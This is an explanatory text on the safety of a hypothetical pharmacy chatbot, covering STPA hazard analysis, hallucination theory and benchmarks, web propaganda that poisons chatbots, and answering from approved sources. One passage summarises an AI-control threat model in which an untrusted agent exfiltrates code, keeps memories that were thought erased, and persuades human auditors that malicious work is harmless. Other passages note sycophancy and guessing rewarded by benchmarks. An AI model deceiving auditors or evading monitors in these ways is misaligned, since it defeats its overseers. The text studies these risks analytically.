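A correct action can be useless if it comes too late. Suppose the checks send 500 drafts a day to the pharmacists, including false alarms, and each draft takes three minutes to review. That is 25 hours of work a day, so even with one pharmacist always on duty, the queue never clears. If the software takes drafts in order of arrival, a suspected overdose waits behind dozens of questions about brand names. A stricter dose check would lengthen the wait, which is a good reason to analyse the check and the rota together.

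A controller can end an ongoing action too soon or too late. Suppose a pharmacist takes over the conversation about the toddler, tells the mother to call an ambulance, and hands the conversation back to the model. Ten minutes later the mother writes that the child is sleepy, and the model answers as if this were a new question about drowsiness. A takeover can also stay open after the pharmacist's shift has ended, so that the mother's messages reach nobody.

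The analyst also looks for good actions that never take effect. For example, the pharmacist may write the correct reply about the strong syrup, but only after the father has closed the page.

Existing safeguards are no reason to leave an entry out. The mother with the tablets might well read the packet first, but STPA is a worst-case method and the analyst does not count on it. Each entry then becomes a constraint with someone or something responsible for it:

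| Unsafe action | Constraint | Who or what must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No handover when a parent reports swallowed tablets | Hand over whenever a message suggests that someone has taken too much, whatever its wording | The model, with the staff who write its instructions responsible for testing them |
| Adult dose released for a child | Release no dose until the conversation gives the age of the person who will take it | The dose check |
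| Pharmacist takes over too late | Put suspected overdoses first and answer them within five minutes | The queue software for the order, the head of the service for the staffing |
| Pharmacist hands back too soon, or leaves a takeover open | Keep a suspected overdose with a pharmacist until one of them records that it is over | The pharmacist on duty, then the next one on the rota |

Enforcing such constraints is a separate problem, and new constraints can create new hazards. For example, if the assistant asks every user's age, some parents will give their own age instead of their child's. The analyst therefore repeats the steps after each change.

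### Causes in the organisation

If the analyst keeps asking why a pharmacist was late, the answers soon involve causes outside the software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) collects such causes from past disasters. In one case, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was enough evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, where it worked differently in ways pilots did not know about. A health service would make a similar mistake if it bought an assistant because hospital pharmacists had used it safely, then let parents use it.

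At Chernobyl, staff put off a safety test for hours so that factories could meet their quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the dangerous state that resulted. When Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. For the medicines assistant, the equivalent would be loosening a dose check that blocks too many drafts, without finding out why it blocks them.

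Warnings are not enough either. Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, a few engineers repeatedly warned about the cold, but nobody had to act on what they said. Kroll and colleagues conclude that people who dissent need protection and real power to affect decisions. They also describe how blame moves downwards, for example to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot's recommendations and who misses a dangerous combination of medicines. With the medicines assistant, the blame would fall on the pharmacist with 25 hours of work in the queue.

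These cases all ended badly, so they cannot show how often the same habits do no harm. This hardly matters for a worst-case analysis, because the analyst only needs to know that such causes are possible.

### Faults that pass between companies

The control structure above leaves out the company that supplies the model, which can change the assistant's behaviour overnight. Suppose the company updates the model to use more everyday language. The draft for the father now says "two teaspoons" instead of "10 ml". The dose check looks for a number of millilitres, finds none, and releases the draft as if it contained no dose. The father pours two teaspoons of the strong syrup, and his daughter gets 500 mg. The supplier's tests had shown an improvement, but the supplier did not know about the dose check, and the health service did not know about the update.

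Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), call this kind of process a cascade. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's service classifies the case as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a crisis response. The result is a formal report to the employer about a moment of stress, although each component did roughly what its owner intended.

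Usually, no company in such a chain can see all of it, and each controls only its own part. Testing the model alone misses these effects, while testing the finished product may catch them but often cannot show where they began. Neumann and Singh suggest tracing data and changes from one component to the next, which will become harder as agents choose their own tools while they work. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not measure how common cascades are. Kroll and colleagues mention a real case of a fault passing from a supplier to its customers, in which a badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers and disrupted transport networks and financial markets.

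STPA can deal with part of this problem if the analyst adds the supplier to the diagram as a controller, with "release a new version" as one of its actions. The missing feedback is then easy to see, and it leads to two constraints: the supplier must give notice of changes, and the dose check must block any dose it cannot read.

### Trials on AI systems

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a scenario from an earlier paper. An AI company does research with an agent it does not fully trust, and uses monitors and human auditors to stop the agent from sending out secret code. Mylius examined one of 18 hazards in detail and traced four unsafe actions to their causes. Some causes were technical, such as a bug that left the agent with memories the company thought it had erased. Nobody had arranged to check that the erasure worked, which is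 a failure of feedback. Other causes were human or organisational. The agent might persuade an auditor that malicious work was harmless, or managers might delay a shutdown to finish urgent research while the security staff lacked the authority to insist on it.

Mylius argues that unstructured methods, such as the expert workshops that AI companies describe, may miss causes like these. The trial is weak evidence for this, because its only comparison was with the earlier paper's outline of a safety case, which did not aim to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. To indicate how much work STPA takes, the paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but that estimate was made in hindsight,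 and one of the two people who wrote the pilot's report also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They found a named party with authority to expand the use of a model inside the company, but none with authority to reduce it. The documents mentioned a power to pause or restrict models without saying who holds it. The companies may have settled these matters privately, but outsiders cannot check. The health service could similarly ask who can switch the assistant off on a Sunday when the head of the service is on holiday.

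Tools for hazard analysis need analysing too. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a program that uses language models to carry out STPA, then applied STPA to such programs. The hazards they identified included a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with errors still in it. They derived eight governance principles from such hazards and tied each one to a place in the code. For example, the program will not email a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer records a reason.

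They then had the program analyse its own design. With a strong pair of models, the analysis covered all eight principles, and with a weaker pair only three. The models had the eight principles in their instructions, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Without them, the weaker pair covered more, an average of 4.7 over three runs. They scored coverage with a keyword search and had no independent analysis by safety engineers for comparison. The study supports using language models to draft a hazard analysis, but not to approve one.

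### STPA and capability thresholds

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that testers can check before anyone has decided how to use a model. These thresholds focus attention on the few outcomes that could do enormous damage. But no plausible threshold would catch an error such as giving a child an adult dose of a medicine, because a model needs no dangerous capability to make that mistake, and a more capable model could make it too.

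An STPA of the medicines assistant has the opposite weakness, because the analyst will not ask whether the underlying model could help with a biological attack unless somebody lists such an attack among the losses.

Mylius therefore proposes using the analysis and capability tests together. If an unsafe action depends on what a model can do, such as persuading an auditor, the analysis shows where a company needs a threshold and what to test. The company then uses the test results to update its process model. One hazard that Carlucci and colleagues list is a mismatch between a company's safeguards and the real capabilities of its deployed model. An accurate test helps to prevent this, but only if the result reaches someone who can change the safeguards in time. They give the example of monitoring with a 30-minute delay, which may be too slow given what an agent can do in that time.

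### Analysts, coverage and probabilities

Two competent analysts can produce different results from the same documents because they have to judge where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. Carlucci and colleagues say this is true of their own work, and that the method lets others inspect these judgements but does not remove them. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for finding causes, which is more rigorous and repeatable but has more steps and takes longer to teach.

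An analyst also cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete. The handbook calls the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but this applies only to the categories. An analyst still has to identify the control actions and the circumstances that make them unsafe. Tetteh and colleagues used a program that automatically creates four entries for every control action, so no model can skip a type. Yet with the same description and settings, the number of entries ranged from 48 to 248 depending on the model, which corresponds to between 12 and 62 control actions. If an analyst leaves the supplier off the diagram, the table may look complete but will not cover updates.

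Finally, STPA gives no probabilities. It lists both the late pharmacist and the crushed tablets without indicating which will happen more often, so a service that can afford only one remedy needs another way to choose. Carlucci and colleagues think probabilities are not available at all for loss of control over advanced AI, because nobody has an established way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, and tests of what models are inclined to do are still immature. The health service is in a better position because it logs 10,000 exchanges a day. Now that it knows what to look for, it can count how many people ask for a dose without saying who will take it.

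## Judging how far a language model's statements can be trusted

The health service can use the log to see what people ask, but not to judge how much to rely on the model's unchecked drafts. Many of the 200 wrong drafts a day would contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, such as a dose that appears in no leaflet. The way a developer trains and grades a model largely determines how often it hallucinates and on which questions.

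### Errors that come from learning language

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. The first stage produces a base model, which learns how probable each piece of text is in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will normally make errors even if every document in the collection is true.

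The proof compares answering with an easier task, sorting true answers from false ones. Imagine a test in which half the answers are true ones from the training text and half are plausible false ones picked at random. Any language model can take this test if an examiner reads off the probability it gives each answer and counts it as "accepted" when that probability is above a cut-off. The cut-off is one divided by the number of false answers that the question allows. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that sorts badly must also answer badly:

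error rate in answering ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

The 2 is there because true answers make up only half of the sorting test. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers above the cut-off and how often those answers occur in the training text. δ is usually small after the first stage, because if it were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would make the model fit its training text better.

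Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80 people out of 100 and has no information about the other 20, so it guesses evenly across all 365 days for each of them. In the sorting test it rejects every false date, but it also rejects the 20 true dates it doesn't know. True dates make up half the test, so its error rate is 10%. Each question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the third term is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.5%. δ is zero. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.5%, and the model actually gives a wrong date for just under 20 of the 100 people.

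A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how much a model's training text left out. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, many other birthdays probably never appeared at all, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The guarantee needs a lot of data, because the theorem lowers this minimum by up to 12 percentage points with a million training examples but by only 1.5 with 100 million.

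Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many documents mention it. The dose of paracetamol is also widely documented, but a warning about a rarely prescribed drug may appear in a single leaflet. The health service should therefore expect its model's errors to cluster on uncommon medicines, where the pharmacists are also least likely to catch them from memory. The comparison is imperfect because doses, unlike birthdays, often follow patterns a model can learn, such as depending on body weight.

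Some errors don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

The theory also defines a fact narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which the 2025 paper builds on, a "fact" is anything the source documents can contain. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper can treat errors as real falsehoods only by assuming that the training text is entirely true. That assumption is the weak point for a health service, because a model that accurately repeats an outdated dose from an old leaflet still gives the wrong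 dose.

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although people often conclude from such proofs that it is inevitable in general. A program that answered from a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it could not help with questions its makers had not foreseen.

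### Grading that rewards a guess

In the second stage, developers train the base model further, partly to reduce its errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this stage because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

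They propose putting a confidence threshold, t, into the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know. Under right-or-wrong grading the same guess is worth +0.6.

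| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong grading | t = 0.5 (error costs 1) | t = 0.75 (error costs 3) | t = 0.9 (error costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues admit that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which the makers of a general benchmark cannot know. The health service can at least estimate that harm. If it considers a wrong dose 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, its confidence threshold for answering should be 0.95. But each "I don't know" sends the question to a pharmacist who may already have 25 hours of work queued. If the service considers a referral as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold drops to 0.90.

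A standing instruction to "answer only if you are 90% sure" would help only if the model's behaviour tracked its real chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models do this. They explain hallucinations through incentives, proving that guessing raises a model's expected score under the usual grading, but they did not retrain a model under the new rule to see how far its hallucinations would fall. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and a developer has an interest in blaming tests that the whole field uses. Their arithmetic is still correct, and at least one widely watched benchmark now deducts points for errors.

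### Measured error rates

That benchmark is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions in six domains, including health and law. Models must answer from memory, without tools or documents. The score runs from −100 to 100. A right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining to answer scores zero, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

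When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis later recorded a best score of 44 on the same version, for GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis then removed questions that had become too easy and launched the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), in October. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%. Its score of 46 means it got about 22% wrong and declined to answer most of the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a score of 54, although its published figures imply that it got only about 59% right. It got fewer than 5% wrong and left the rest without a full answer. If each wrong answer lost a model 3 points, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 only 2. A health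 service that chose between them by accuracy would pick Claude Fable 5.1, which gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

These percentages are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions, because the benchmark uses questions chosen to be hard for the best models. A low hallucination rate is also not enough by itself, because Artificial Analysis calculates it as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, regardless of how many there were. On the older version, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, because it declined nearly every question it could not answer.

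News questions are closer to everyday use. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 questions that audiences had asked. The broadcasters put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). Accuracy problems were about equally common across the four assistants, at 18% to 22% of answers, but Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers and the others in no more than 24%.

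The 45% includes true statements with a missing or irrelevant link and answers that left out necessary context, so it is not a hallucination rate. The journalists were also judging how competing products had treated their own employers' work. The rate varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

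The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, though the comparison with the earlier BBC study is rough. Assistants have changed a great deal since then, but the EBU still cited the 2025 study when it called for regulation in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to an international survey used chatbots for news.

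Court records provide a count of AI hallucination cases, not a rate. In June 2023, a New York court dealt with a filing in Mata v. Avianca that contained ten precedents invented by ChatGPT. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 4 June 2026 it held 1,545, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), an increase of about five cases a day.

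Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right, so these figures cannot show how reliable the models are. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) describes the total, then 719, as tiny compared with the volume of American litigation, but notes that courts may miss other cases. The growth could come from wider use, closer checking by opponents and judges, or both. The cases do show that trained professionals, who had a duty to the court and a way to look up every precedent, still submitted invented precedents without checking them.

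On some well-defined tasks, AI now does far better than professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, that compared general physicians with the AI system MAI-DxO. Both diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

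MAI-DxO uses software to direct language models through the steps of a diagnosis, so its results don't show how well a model performs when answering from memory alone. The simulation also supplied accurate findings whenever anyone asked for them. The medicines assistant, by contrast, gets only what a parent thinks to type, and people in the trial by Bean and colleagues often left out important information.

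### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even if the health service accepts that 98% of its drafts are right, the father can't tell whether his answer is one of the other 2%, because a wrong draft reads exactly like a right one. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". When they asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong. Hesitation or clumsy phrasing sometimes shows that a human writer doesn't know the subject. Readers who rely on such signs will trust a language model too much. BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately.

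A reliable measure of confidence would partly make up for this. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. According to OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and noticeably less so after the second. Good calibration could help the health service more than a small gain in accuracy. Suppose its pharmacists can review 500 drafts a day. If they review the 500 with the lowest confidence, and these include 150 of the 200 wrong ones, 50 errors will go out. If the confidence figures are unrelated to accuracy, those 500 drafts will contain about 10 errors, and about 190 will go out.

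Users' questions can also contain mistakes. A father might ask, "Why is it all right to double the dose at bedtime?" An answer that explains why accepts a false premise, and a model trained on people's preferences may learn to agree because people tend to like agreement. Researchers call this sycophancy, and accuracy tests with neutral questions will not detect it. A model can also be too ready to correct people. In 2025, just after two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, a Finnish broadcaster asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film.

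Links to sources are often wrong, which makes it harder for readers to check statements for themselves. For example, ChatGPT cited a Finnish broadcaster's Wikipedia page for a statement about the Pope. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had no support in the sources cited. Most of those claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. A correct link helps only the people who open it. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

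Answers can also be out of date. In May 2025, three of the four assistants in the EBU study named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date of his death. When asked about bird flu, Copilot also reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Web access did not prevent either mistake. Out-of-date advice about medicines is particularly hard to spot because it was once correct, and there may be far more old pages recommending a withdrawn product than notices of its withdrawal.

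### Planted falsehoods

Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood can publish it widely, so that it may end up in the chatbot's training text or web search results. Pro-Russian networks already publish large numbers of articles, some written with AI, and researchers worry that this material will influence models' answers.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading tools repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The newer tools searched the web and answered every question, behaviour that right-or-wrong grading rewards. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of a little over 28% for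 11 chatbots in January 2026, though that round used only ten false claims.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes a more careful test with a better result. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. All six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Overall, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so the remaining quarter includes some that were partly right.

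When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

Planting false stories works best where little reliable material exists. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. This correlation doesn't show that the citations caused the failures, because a story with few honest reports about it would produce the same pattern. A chatbot can also cite a propaganda site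 without presenting its claims as true. In September 2026, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* reported the findings of Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group. In NPR's test, however, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them.

The companies can correct individual failures quickly. After NPR shared the questions Microsoft's search summaries had failed on, those questions stopped producing a summary. That protects anyone who asks the same question again, but repeating the test would now make the product look better than it is.

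A medicines assistant that drew on the open web would be vulnerable in the same way. A company selling a herbal remedy could publish hundreds of pages claiming that the remedy is safe to take with blood thinners, and if the remedy is obscure, there might be no accurate page to contradict them. Taking answers only from the approved list prevents this, as long as nobody can tamper with the list.

### Careless speech

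Most of these errors are small and unintended, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* that they are still harmful. They call output "careless speech" when it is plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. A slightly wrong date or a misattributed finding harms no one in particular, but they expect millions of such errors to gradually degrade knowledge and make it more uniform, with long-term risks to science, education and the facts that people in a democracy share.

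Existing legal duties to tell the truth often do not bind private companies, and they cover platforms or people rather than hybrids such as chatbots, according to a Royal Society news release in Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a legal duty on model providers to reduce careless speech. Providers would have to disclose their training data and the limits of their models, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the models' output, according to a summary by the University of Oxford (2024). Under the proposal, open, democratic processes would also help decide how to align models with the truth, so that a few companies do not control what counts as true.

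People and search engines make mistakes too. NPR compared the chatbots it tested with the first page of results from four search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the searches, but AI summaries in search engines failed more often than the links below them, so whether AI is more reliable than search depends on the product. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of such questions right with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic". Wack added that traditional search had never been neutral either. If physicians get 64% of very hard cases wrong, an AI system's 17% error rate is no reason to prefer physicians for those cases.

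This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfection, and it weakens the case for keeping people away from chatbots. It is less effective against Wachter and colleagues, whose argument does not depend on a chatbot being worse than a search engine for any single question. Different doctors make different mistakes, and patients can get a second opinion. Millions of people who ask the same model the same question may all get the same mistake, and they see fewer signs of uncertainty than someone looking at ten conflicting links. But the claim that knowledge will degrade is still a prediction. Error rates per answer cannot confirm it, since they don't measure how many errors people believe, repeat or later correct.

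A duty of truthfulness would also have a drawback, as the scoring rule shows. A company that is penalised for errors but not for silence will make its model decline more often, and some of the people it turns away will get a worse answer elsewhere. The health service therefore has to compare the model with the alternative for each kind of question. For a child's paracetamol dose, the alternative is the leaflet in the box, which is nearly always right, so a model answering from memory would have to be extremely accurate to be an improvement. For a question about two uncommon medicines late on a Sunday evening, the alternative may be a web forum. The model's memory is also likely to be worst on such questions, so the service has good reason to give it the approved text to work from.

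## Making the system answer from approved sources

A language model can state a fact from its training or from a text that the system has given it. The user sees the same sentence either way, but the difference matters when the sentence is wrong. If a health service's approved list of doses contains an error, the pharmacist who maintains that entry can correct it, and later answers will use the correction. Nobody maintains a model's memory this way. A health service that uses the model only as an interface to the list can say who is responsible for each dose, whichever model it buys.

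### Models as translators

*To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) proposes that, as a general rule in science and education, people give a model accurate text and ask it only to change the form, for example by turning bullet points into prose or a technical passage into plain language. "Zero-shot" means that the model has had no special training for that material.

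When asked to summarise the GDPR, the European data protection law, ChatGPT 3.5 wrongly said that an organisation needs explicit consent to process personal data. When given a list of vetted facts, adapted from guidance by the UK's data protection regulator, and asked to summarise that instead, it correctly described consent as one of several legal grounds. Two answers from a model that is now very old are weak evidence of error rates, but the second summary is also easier to check, because a reader can compare it with the list and spot anything the model added, whereas checking the first requires already knowing the law.

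Mittelstadt and colleagues don't claim that supplied text prevents every error. They also concede that their rule "restricts LLMs as knowledge generators", which is the main objection to it. A model has learned from far more medical text than any pharmacist could read, and it can make connections that no approved page makes. MAI-DxO, the system that outperformed physicians on hard diagnoses, would be of little use if it could only rephrase a page. The rule also assumes that somebody has already written the right text, but perhaps nobody has written it for a question about two uncommon medicines.

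A system limited to approved sources can still combine facts from them. The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, answers only from official guidance. In an example from the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), a new parent asks what help is available, and the chatbot combines guidance from the tax authority and two other departments into one answer. No one is responsible for the combined answer, even though each fact in it comes from a department that is responsible for that fact. Similarly, the medicines list might correctly say that one drug should be taken with food and another on an empty stomach, and the model might turn this into a daily timetable that no pharmacist has approved. The rule therefore suits single facts, such as doses, much better than plans or diagnoses.

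### Keeping the collection current

Developers of such a system must first choose which texts the model may use. The GOV.UK Chat team removes pages that contain personal data and prioritises authoritative, up-to-date ones, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

Official pages can still be wrong. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a search for the cost of setting up a charity in the UK. An AI overview gave the price as £40 by post or £13 online, but since 1 February 2026 incorporating a company had cost £124 by post or £100 online. The government's main page was correct, but the AI had used an old, unmaintained government page that mentioned charities and that hardly anyone would have found before AI search.

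Their department then found 150 guidance pages that had no owner, no update in five years and fewer than 11 views in that time. Staff redirected these pages instead of adding banners to mark them as out of date, because people in earlier user research had skipped such banners. The department is also testing a plan to review pages at least every six months.

An outdated entry can get through every later step because the citation does support the claim. Each entry in the medicines list therefore needs an owner and an expiry date. The software stops using an expired entry until someone has reviewed it.

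### Finding the right passage

GOV.UK Chat searches by meaning. It converts the question and every passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and picks the passages closest to the question. This helps when people use everyday words, but a passage can be close in meaning and still be the wrong one. For example, the entries for the standard and slow-release tablets of the same painkiller may be almost identical except for the dose. If the system picks the wrong entry, the reply will be fluent and correctly cited but will describe the wrong tablet. The user can notice this only if the reply names the product, so the assistant should always state the medicine, its form and its strength.

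How developers divide pages also matters. In GOV.UK Chat's first trial, some questions went unanswered because the relevant page was too long. The developers now split pages into sections and keep the headings with each one. Without its heading, a section might read "one tablet up to three times a day" with no sign that this applies only to adults.

The search can also miss a relevant passage. The user then reads that no information is available and may wrongly conclude that no guidance exists.

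### Drafting from the passage

A model can be given the right passage and still misread it. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, point out that a government page often contains several conditional rules, such as one for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens. Medicine leaflets also contain conditional rules. Suppose a leaflet says not to take a painkiller with a blood thinner unless a doctor is monitoring the patient. If the model leaves out the condition, a patient whose doctor prescribed both may stop taking one of them. A hurried reader who checks the citation may miss the error, because it leads to the right page and the wording there is nearly the same.

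The model may also fill a gap from memory, even when instructed to use only the supplied text. The added sentence looks just like the others, so the service needs a separate step that compares the draft with its sources.

### Matching each claim to its source

In this step, a program or person splits the draft into separate claims and looks for a passage that supports each one. "10 ml up to four times in 24 hours" contains two claims, one about the volume and one about the frequency. Some organisations skip this step. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the campaign group Open Rights Group in October 2026, reports that the Home Office has no quality check on the text its asylum policy search tool generates. According to the group, the Home Office uses the tool in every asylum decision.

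Retrieval does not remove the need for checking, as tests of legal research tools have shown. Companies that sell these tools had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without such a tool. A promise about citations also does not guarantee accurate answers, since a real case can be cited for something it does not say.

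Those products are now two years old, but newer systems have a similar problem. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. They checked whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the claim. These are some of their results for commercial models:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
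|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually be reassured, often wrongly. Cited claims were less likely to be supported when the models could search more. With a limit of two tool calls, 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims had support, compared with 46% at ten calls and 17% at 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, support fell from 80% at two calls to 58% at 150. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have too many sources, though longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

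Other measurements give quite different figures. On a 2025 benchmark of 100 research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). On another benchmark, drawn from questions people had asked Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Part of the variation comes from differences in method. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been for. They also used a language model to judge the citations, and they did not test closed collections like the medicines list. The service can't predict the assistant's error rate from these figures, but they are a reason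 to measure it and to supply only a few passages per question.

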